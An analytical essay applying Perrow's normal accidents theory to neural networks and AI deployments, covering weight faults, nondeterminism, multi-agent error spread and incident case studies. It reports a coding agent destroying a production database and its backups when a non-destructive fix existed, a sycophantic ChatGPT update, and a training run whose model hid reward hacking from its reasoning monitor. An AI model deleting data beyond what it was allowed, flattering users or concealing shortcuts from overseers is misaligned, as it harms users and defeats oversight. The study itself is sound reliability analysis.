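The super weight is in an early layer, where it helps produce one extremely large number. Residual connections carry that number through all later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. One effect is a lower probability for common words such as "the". Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable word was "the", at 9 per cent. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the large number, the model regained only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also have other effects.

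In Perrow's terms, this is an extreme common-mode connection, since one component supports nearly everything the model does. But losing it is a component failure, because it requires no second fault. A random bit flip in the weights has only about one chance in seven billion of hitting it. Yu and colleagues located such weights by running the model on a single prompt and found no more than six in any model they examined, so engineers could easily keep protected copies.

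*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) later reported similar weights in mixture-of-experts models, where removing them leads to repetitive, uninformative text. Qin (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that switching off 3 to 10 particular neurons destroys a model's language ability, and that the collapse is abrupt once the damage passes a threshold. A threshold matters for Perrow's question because one more loss can do far more harm after earlier losses than it would alone.

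The damage is also easier to repair than it looks. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post about the small model OLMo-1B, describes a patch to one row of weights that recovered around 93 per cent of the lost performance. The patch reached a similar result through a different pattern of many weights, rather than by recreating the missing one.

### Rounding and long answers

Computers store a limited number of digits for each number, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 plus 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

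This affects anyone who uses a model over the internet. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server splits up its sums. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), identified changes in load, which alter the batch size, as the main reason the same prompt can get different answers even when the software always picks the most probable token. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

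A tiny rounding difference can change which word a model picks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a model giving "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 in one run. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64. Once the software has picked a word, that word becomes part of the input, so later layers can't average the difference away. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a model whose output is fed back to it in continuous form, and likewise found that the extra growth of differences under steering came mainly from the stage where next tokens compete.

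Long answers give this more chances to happen. If every step has a probability $p$ of producing a changed token, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens stays identical is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a 500-token answer stays the same about 95 per cent of the time, a 10,000-token answer about 37 per cent, and a 30,000-token answer about 5 per cent. The formula assumes an equal risk at every step, but real changes cluster where two tokens are almost equally likely.

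Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with each model always picking the most probable token. When a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer fraction digits than float16, its answers to more than 90 per cent of a set of mathematics problems differed between at least two of the 12 setups. With 32-bit numbers, its answers differed for only 2.2 per cent of the problems.

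The answers differed between setups, but they were mostly no worse. On those same problems, the model's accuracy varied between setups with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. On a competition test the standard deviation was 9 points, but that test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each competition problem and averaged the results, the variation dropped to 0.4 points, no more than with 32-bit numbers. Rounding made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the average. Someone who relies on a single answer can still get a wrong one because of rounding.

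Rounding differences can do harm when a process depends on two calculations agreeing. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another calculates the weight updates. If the programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the second program updates the weights as if the answers had come from a slightly different model. Course slides from UNC Charlotte, summarising Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, report that training became unstable when this mismatch was left uncorrected but was stable when the arithmetic matched exactly.

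Engineers can make the arithmetic independent of the batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's method slows the main calculations by about 20 per cent and still gives different results on different types of chip. The ability to rerun a network exactly is one of its main advantages over a chemical plant, but it requires slower calculations, and many services go without it.

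Some errors in generated text also reinforce themselves. Farid had two small models, GPT-2 and a Pythia model, continue 40 prompts by always picking the most probable token, and 37 of the continuations from each model ended in a loop. In GPT-2, the loops became harder to leave with each repetition. At the point in the second cycle where the loop was easiest to leave, the best alternative token was typically about 70 per cent as probable as the repeated one. By the twentieth cycle, it was less than 3 per cent as probable. Making the choice of tokens more random whenever a loop began reduced exact loops from 68 per cent of outputs to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the outputs were still repetitive because the repeated text remained in the input. A newer small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, didn't repeat itself exactly, but with little randomness it kept rewording the same step and ran out of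 tokens on 13 of 18 problems.

### Missing parts and self-repair

Networks do not generally magnify small faults. Developers routinely compress them by storing weights with fewer digits to save memory, which introduces a small error into almost every weight but does not ruin the network. Yu and colleagues found that even crude rounding works much better if the software keeps the few super weights, and the large numbers they produce, at full precision.

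Storing numbers with fewer digits can even make a network more robust. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so a flipped bit can move it by at most half its range, whereas a flip in float16 can multiply a number by 65,536. Huang and colleagues used 8-bit integers for one vulnerable type of calculation in Phi. This lowered accuracy on the science test from 85.2 to 84.4 per cent when there were no faults, but raised it from 81.8 to 83.0 per cent when there were.

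Networks can also lose whole layers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 versions of models from four families, each with a different set of layers missing. In some versions they patched the gap with a simple linear calculation, which recovered part of the lost quality. The best layers to remove were spread out without the patch but formed one continuous block with it, because the patch absorbs much of the interaction between neighbouring layers. Methods that ignored the patch when choosing layers did as much as 189 per cent worse than the best choice. Because layers interact, the damage from removing several is not simply the sum of the damage from removing each one.

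How replaceable a layer seems also depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares copying one layer's weights over another's with exchanging the two layers. Exchanging neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B always changed the model's predictions less than copying one over the other did. This suggests that the order of those layers matters less than having both of them.

Some networks also appear to repair themselves. A language model given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a bag to" should continue with "Anna", and certain components copy the name into place. When researchers remove these components from a small model, others partly take over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between the layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the *Hydra effect* after the monster that regrew its heads. Rushing and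 Nanda later traced part of it to normalisation, which scales up whatever remains when a component is missing.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of this apparent repair is already present in the undamaged network. Suppose one component raises the score of the right name by 5, and a second responds by lowering it by 2. If researchers remove the first, the second stops lowering the score, so the score drops by 3 instead of 5, even though no component has taken over the first one's work. This still reduces the damage, but it gives less reason to expect a network to cope with new kinds of fault.

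Genuine backups create interactions between faults. Suppose removing the main component lowers a network's score by 1 point, removing its backup has no effect, and removing both lowers the score by 6. The interaction is then $I = 6 - 1 - 0 = 5$. Researchers find backups in a similar way, by removing the main components and checking which others then matter more. A network that tolerates almost any single fault may therefore contain many pairs of faults that do far more harm together than separately, and a test that removes one part at a time will miss them. Such pairs support the second premise better than the growth of single errors does. Still, two independent random faults are very unlikely to hit both a component and its backup.

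### Random faults and chosen ones

Networks tolerate most random faults but can fail badly when a fault hits one of a few critical places or pushes in exactly the wrong direction. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either 1 or −1, and a fault changes every input by 0.01. If the changes are randomly up or down, most of them cancel, and the sum typically changes by

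$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$$

If someone chooses the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, nothing cancels, and the sum changes by

$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$$

The individual changes are equally small whether they are random or chosen. Random changes would almost never have even a tenth of the effect of chosen ones, because an effect that large is ten standard deviations from the average for random changes.

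Attackers exploit this with *adversarial inputs*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Since 2013, researchers have shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. For a very small change, a network behaves roughly like one large weighted sum. An attacker who has the weights can find the most damaging direction of change with the method used in training, by calculating how the loss responds to each number in the input instead of each weight.

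Chance alone is very unlikely to reproduce a deliberate attack. Faults are more dangerous when they share a cause, because they can all change the network in the same direction. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that produced emergent misalignment did this, while thousands of unrelated errors of the same size would probably have largely cancelled out. A defective chip can also repeat the same error at every training step, so later steps have to keep correcting it.

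## Tight coupling: time, slack and substitutes in deployed systems

The third premise of the five-step argument is that neural networks are tightly coupled, meaning that people have little time before damage spreads and little to fall back on. Experiments with super weights and flipped bits showed that one tiny change can ruin a whole model. They measured sensitivity, or how much damage a fault does, so they don't prove tight coupling.

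### Perrow's six traits

*Accidents, Normal* lists six traits of tightly coupled systems beside their opposites:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| The steps have a fixed order | People can change the order |
| Only one method works | Other methods are available |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | There can be slack |
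| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | Some happen to be available |
| Substitutes are few and planned in advance | People can find them when needed |

None of the six features of tight coupling concerns the size of a fault's effect. Losing a super weight has a large effect on a network, but an engineer with a saved copy of the model can restore the weight, and nothing gets worse in the meantime. Most small faults barely affect a heavy train, but its driver cannot steer round a car on the track or stop quickly. Bianchi and colleagues blur the distinction between sensitivity and tight coupling by describing tight coupling as a state in which one part can have "a major effect on another". By that description, a sensitive network would be tightly coupled even when there was plenty of time to repair it.

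A forward pass has two of the six traits of tight coupling, since its layers must run in order and there is only one way to compute them. Otherwise it is loosely coupled. Engineers can stop it, run it again or use another model, and some networks have an unplanned backup because they can repair themselves. Rounding differences may slightly change the output of a rerun, but they seldom make the answers worse on average.

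A training run also has a fixed order, but engineers can pause it, and the copies of the model they save along the way are a planned buffer. How much work they lose depends on how soon they notice a fault. If they save a copy every 1,000 steps, they lose about 500 steps on average when they spot the fault at once, and at least 50,000 when they spot it 50,000 steps later. Repeating that many steps could be very expensive, but if nobody is using the model yet, the fault does no harm outside the company while the engineers decide what to do.

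The third premise therefore fails for the network and mostly fails for training. For a deployed system, the answer depends on the design.

### One task, three designs

Suppose a company wants to remove duplicate customer records from its database. It could have a language model draft the commands for an engineer to check and run. It could use an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, and require approval before each command. Or it could let the agent run commands on the live database without approval.

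| Trait of tight coupling | Model drafts, engineer runs | Agent asks first | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot wait | No | No | Yes, in practice |
| Fixed order | No | No | No |
| Only one method | No | No | No |
| Little slack | No | Partly | Yes |
| Buffers only by design | No | Partly | Yes |
| Few substitutes | No | No | Partly |

The engineer with a draft can leave it until tomorrow, rewrite it or do the job by hand, and may happen to notice a mistake that no automatic check would catch. The agent that asks first also waits, but the only slack is the attention of the one person it asks. When the agent acts alone, each command follows the last within seconds, and only safeguards set up in advance can stop it. Staff can take over afterwards, but they have to work with whatever data is left.

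Even an agent working alone can change the order of its steps or try another method. Perrow counted this flexibility as loose coupling because it helps operators recover from trouble. Here the agent has the flexibility, which may not help the staff. An agent that meets an obstacle can also switch to a more dangerous method.

In April 2026 a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. The agent had deleted a storage volume when a non-destructive fix was available. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

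TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane, who spoke for PocketOS, put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. The hosting company, Railway, kept backups on the same volume as the live data and let a single API call delete that volume without confirmation. The agent's access token also worked across environments that should have been separate. People had nine seconds to notice the problem, diagnose it and act.

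The recovery was much more loosely coupled. The website Botcrawl reports that PocketOS started from a three-month-old backup and rebuilt customer records from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Nobody had kept these sources as a backup, so they are a good example of substitutes that people find when they need them. Railway later recovered the data and changed its interface to delay deletions.

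Asking a person first would have helped only if that person was paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so this rate alone does not show that people are careless. More worryingly, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent) in a test, according to Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's data. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

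An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic has since made such checking the default on several of its plans. In Perrow's terms, the company has replaced slack with a designed buffer. The buffer catches more mistakes, but a person no longer gets a pause to notice what the classifier missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if it lacks context about the user's systems, and still recommends isolated environments.

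People may check an agent's work more carefully when they are asked to do it less often. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. The difference suggests that they read plans more closely, although they probably rejected many for reasons unrelated to safety. A company could ask an engineer to approve the whole plan for removing duplicate records, then let the agent run it on a copy of the database.

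### From separate models to connected ones

Engineers worried about connected models well before language-model agents existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) stated the principle that "changing anything changes everything". A model learns from its inputs in combination, so changing one input can alter how much the retrained model relies on all the others.

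They also described models that learn to correct the errors of an earlier model. Suppose one model's delivery time estimates are always ten minutes too low, and a second model adds ten minutes. If engineers fix the first model, the combined estimate becomes ten minutes too high, so they can't substitute a better first model without also changing the second. The principle is mainly about interactive complexity, and it leads to tight coupling only if the changes take effect before anyone can test them.

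Bianchi and colleagues judged in 2023 that AI models were not tightly coupled, but they noted some exceptions. Some chatbots already passed text through a series of models, and some developers used one model's output as the reward for training another. Both practices have since spread, and agents now also act on live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer who started 2,425 sessions with a coding agent within months. Some of his jobs, such as compiling daily notes from several workplace programs, run unattended.

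Using a model to grade other models removes the delay in which a person could read a sample of answers and correct grading mistakes before training starts. If the model's grades serve directly as rewards, a mistake changes the weights at the next step, and the trained model may learn to repeat whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

This shift supports the forecast by Bianchi and colleagues, but only for some systems. The coupling has hardly changed in systems where people read a model's drafts before sending them.

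### How errors pass between agents

In a system of several agents, one agent's output is often another's input. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records from seven such systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44 per cent came from the design of the system, 32 per cent from interactions between agents and 24 per cent from poor checking of the result. Many of the systems had an agent to check the work, but its checks were often superficial. One system's success rate rose by 15.6 per cent when the researchers added a further check.

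A language model labelled most of the records, although human experts had agreed closely on a smaller set. The agents also used models that are now old. More importantly for Perrow's theory, a count of failure types does not show how far any one error spread or whether two errors did more harm together.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how a single error spread through six popular frameworks for building agent teams. They gave the agent at the entry point an outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on it, including any whose job was to review the others' work.

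Their model of the spread resembles models of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an agent picks up the error from another agent in one round, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops it. While few agents have the error, their number is multiplied in each round by about

$$1 - \delta + \beta\rho$$

where $\rho$ depends on who reads whose messages. If everyone in a group of $n$ agents reads everyone else, $\rho$ is $n - 1$. For groups of this kind, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.37 and $\delta$ at 0.025. With five agents the factor is

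$$1 - 0.025 + 0.37 \times 4 = 2.455$$

so the error more than doubles its reach in an early round. The formula does not work for a one-way chain, where $\rho$ is zero although an error can still move from each agent to the next. The very low $\delta$ may matter more, because it means that agents hardly ever dropped the error on their own.

The experiment was a severe test because the notice was part of the first agent's instructions, which it could reasonably treat as reliable. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final result. The rate was 46.7 per cent for one framework on logic and calculation problems, and below 12 per cent in every other reported case. An error's apparent authority therefore seems to have a large effect on whether it spreads.

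Errors also spread further from a manager agent than from a worker. In two frameworks with a manager and several workers, an error given to the manager reached every agent, while an error given to a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A manager agent can stop its workers' mistakes but can also spread its own throughout the system. Perrow had described a similar dilemma in human organisations. Tight coupling calls for central control, because someone with a view of the whole system must respond at once, while complex interactions call for decisions by people close to the trouble.

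Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also found that central coordination helped to contain errors. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools and similar computing budgets. They report that errors were amplified "17.2×" in teams whose members worked independently and "4.4×" in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

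The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and a single agent 34.9 per cent, so the team had 43 per cent fewer failures. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, independent agents succeeded only 17.0 per cent of the time, against 56.8 per cent for a single agent, and so failed almost twice as often. Wasted effort contributed to these failures, along with spreading errors. A single agent could make a wall in three steps, while teams split the job into needless parts and used up their budget on messages.

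Other failures are closer to Perrow's idea of trouble passing from one stage to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a series of agents estimating a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's views and the group abandoned a correct minority opinion, so adding reviewers can remove right answers as well as wrong ones.

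Separating the agents changes how they fail but does not prevent failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have different owners and private information. Some failures that depend on a shared process, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same way, but other failures replace them, such as an agent never finding out that another has the ability it needs.

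### Can a second model serve as a backup?

Asking a second model to check the first is a cheap way for a company to loosen the coupling, but it works less well than it would if models made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

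As a result, a model that grades another tends to miss mistakes that both make. In the same paper, graders overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

A panel of graders offers less protection than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

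$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more similar judges cannot raise this number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member alone. Human judges were considerably more independent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

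The same correlation shows what a single backup is worth. If two models each make errors at a rate $p$, both are wrong at a rate of

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\phi = 0.391$, both models are wrong about 4.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. The backup still more than halves the risk of having no right answer, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of four or five.

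Even correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations. Chen attributes the excess to a "common-mode" cause that affects all the models together, a term close to Perrow's own. However, 17 is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these failures.

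The type of task matters too. No question on a multiple-choice science test was answered wrongly by every model, but 12.7 per cent were when Chen asked for free-form answers to the same questions. A second model is also a good substitute when the first model's provider has an outage, because then it only has to be running.

Shared errors can couple organisations that have no dealings with each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3 per cent, of applicants would be rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent were. Every firm was hiring for the same job, and some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it, so this figure does not measure unfair rejections. But an applicant whom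 one model wrongly rejects has fewer alternatives than there are other firms, because other models may make the same error.

### Coupling as a design choice

The best objection to the third premise is that people choose how tightly to couple software. A programmer can add a delay to a delete command in an afternoon. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, share Maas's concern about speed, but they trace an agent's power to delete a live system to permissions a person defined.

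Deployers have several ways to loosen the coupling. *Rollback* restores an earlier state, so it provides a substitute for damaged data. *Isolation* runs the agent on a copy or behind a barrier, so a mistake there cannot reach live systems. A *rate limit* gives people more time. If an agent changes $r$ records a second and people need $T$ seconds to stop it, it changes

$$N = rT$$

records before they do. At 100 records a second and a ten-minute response, that is 60,000 records. At one record a second, it is 600. But a rate limit would not have saved PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage. That case needed a delay, separate backups or a narrower access token.

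Rollback works best for changes inside a computer. A company can restore deleted records, but it cannot unsend an email, and it may be unable to recover a payment or make a leaked password secret again. Isolation is safe but high-maintenance, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because engineers must configure each new ability the agent needs.

Switching an agent off also becomes harder when the agent is responsible for repairs. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, considers a proposal that agents respond first when a computer service fails and call a person only if they cannot fix it. He expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about an outage in which the agents' repairs make things worse before anyone is called. People would then have to understand the original fault and the failed repairs together, perhaps while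 the agents keep making changes. This is a prediction, and a firm rule that agents stop after one failed repair would make such an outage less likely.

Perrow's answer to the argument from choice is that competition pushes people towards tight coupling and makes companies run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger". He contrasted Canadian reactors, reportedly more forgiving but less efficient, with the American "race horse" models. Some evidence suggests the same pressure exists in AI. Anthropic reports that business users who let the agent work without asking for approval each time ship about 25 per cent more code changes. Those users may have been more productive anyway, but a company that sees such a figure has a reason to remove the wait for approval. Bianchi and colleagues note that a faster model with the same error rate makes more errors in the same time.

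Competition can also favour looser designs. Teams of agents are often more expensive than a single agent. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that they used 4 to 220 times as much input text, while their advantage in accuracy shrank as models improved. A company trying to save money may therefore choose a single agent, which leaves fewer handoffs that can go wrong. After the deletion became public, Railway also had a commercial reason to add a delay. The slack that Anthropic's users gave up offered little protection if people stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

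Competition therefore explains why some slack disappears, but not why a company would keep its backups on the same volume as its live data, since separating them would not have slowed the agent down. A better explanation for PocketOS is that different companies made the choices. PocketOS chose to use the agent, while Railway decided how deletion worked and was promoting coding agents to its customers. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere, but it would first have had to realise that one call could delete everything it stored at Railway.

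## Four AI incidents tested against the definition of a system accident

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and had a fairly obvious cause. Other AI incidents have lasted for days or weeks and involved several faults at once, which makes them better tests of Perrow's theory. His definition of a system accident and his account of Three Mile Island suggest five questions:

1. Were there several failures?
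2. Was each one minor on its own?
3. Was their interaction unanticipated?
4. Were the operators unable to understand it for a critical time?
5. Did tight coupling stop them from containing it?

The first and third questions restate the definition, so an incident is a system accident only if the answer to both is yes. The second reflects Perrow's judgement of the four failures at Three Mile Island. The fourth and fifth test for interactive complexity and tight coupling.

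The table applies the questions to Three Mile Island and to four AI incidents: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, three overlapping bugs at Anthropic, a training run at Google that penalized the wrong text, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face.

| Incident | Several failures | Each minor | Unanticipated | Not understood in time | Coupling prevented containment |
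|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT update | Yes | Unproven | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic's bugs | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google's training run | No | No second failure | No interaction | Unknown | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Some | Partly | Yes | Partly |

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in use for about five days.

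OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had "looked beneficial individually". One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to be told they are right. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

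For example, suppose training favours an honest answer over a flattering one by a margin of 1, and each of three changes reduces the margin by 0.4. One change leaves a margin of 0.6 and two leave 0.2, so training still favours the honest answer. With all three, the margin is −0.2 and training starts to favour the flattering one.

That would be the kind of interaction Perrow described, but OpenAI's evidence for it is weak. The company called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that the changes "may have" combined in this way. None of its tests before the launch specifically tracked sycophancy, so a change could have looked beneficial because nobody measured the harm it did. Three days before that assessment, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If so, one change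 may have caused most of the sycophancy. Engineers could test this by training the model with each change separately and measuring the flattery, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

Expert testers had also reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. But a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' doubts were vague, so overruling them was a smaller mistake than those that led Perrow to exclude *Challenger*. Still, the company knew about the risk and could have tested for it, as it has since promised to do.

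The operators could return to the old version without first understanding the cause. On present evidence, this was a component failure accident, and the decisive failure was a missing test. It would look more like a system accident if OpenAI showed that no single change produced much flattery by itself.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In early August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. At first the complaints looked like ordinary variation, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. It found three bugs in the software that runs the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

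| Bug | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix released from 4 September |
| Wrong setting | 25 August | Answers occasionally contained stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Reversed between 4 and 12 September |

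The routing error provides the clearest example of an interaction. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the way they spread requests across servers, and this unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were affected. If the routine change would have done no harm without the routing error, then

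$$I = 16 - 0.8 - 0 + 0 = 15.2$$

percentage points. This compares a single bad hour with an initial rate, so it probably overstates the typical effect. But two minor faults together multiplied the number of misdirected requests by 20 in that hour. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users had a much worse experience than others. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

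The events behind the token selection bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates and added a workaround. They later traced this to a mismatch in precision. Some parts of the program handled probabilities with 16 binary digits and others with 32, so rounding could change which token ranked highest. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug was very hard to diagnose because its behaviour changed depending on which unrelated operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

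On its own, this bug is closer to one of Downer's epistemic accidents than to a system accident. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed, with good reason, that they had found the root cause. The rounding mismatch was real, and they had reproduced its effects. The problem also recurred, as Downer would expect. After finding it in Haiku 3.5, the engineers saw signs of it in a second model, Opus 3. The wrong setting, which they reversed after eight days, was an ordinary component failure.

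The three bugs made each other harder to diagnose, though Anthropic does not report that any of them made the others more damaging. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' reports contradicted each other and did not point to a single cause. Two otherwise desirable features also made diagnosis harder. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the company's usual tests missed the decline.

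On 12 September the company announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes, 38 days after the first bug appeared and two weeks after complaints spiked. Noticing and diagnosing the bugs took most of this time. Once engineers understood a bug, they could usually reverse the change that caused it, although the routing fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own services. Meanwhile, most requests still went to the right servers, and customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were barely affected.

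The episode as a whole meets the definition of a system accident. The answer to every question except the one about coupling is yes or mostly yes. The episode belongs with universities on Perrow's chart because the failures were confusing but people had time to recover from them.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through an unintended shortcut. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might change it to recognise the test cases and print the expected results.

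*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less.

The second happened, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused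 the model to mention hacking less.

If the features in the solutions are a fair guide, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. By this rough estimate, silent hacks rose from about 11 to $0.364 \times 126$, or about 46. Silent hacking roughly quadrupled, but someone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. The indicator lamp at Three Mile Island was misleading in a similar way, but it did not become more misleading with use.

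The only failure was the misplaced penalty, which was foreseeable. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and it presented this run as an example of why. The quoted passage does not give the time taken to diagnose the problem, but the delay could have done little harm because this was a small run and not part of any production model. In Perrow's scheme it was a component failure and barely counts as an accident.

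The run still matters to his theory because the same mistake could combine with another fault to cause a system accident. Suppose it affected a model that a company later used as an agent, and someone accidentally gave that agent access to the payroll. Normally a monitor would detect the agent's plan to use the payroll in its written reasoning, and staff would withdraw the access. With both faults, the agent might use the payroll without writing anything the monitor could catch. Written reasoning is a common-mode connection in this respect, because the model uses it to work out answers and people use it to supervise the model.

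### The break-in at Hugging Face

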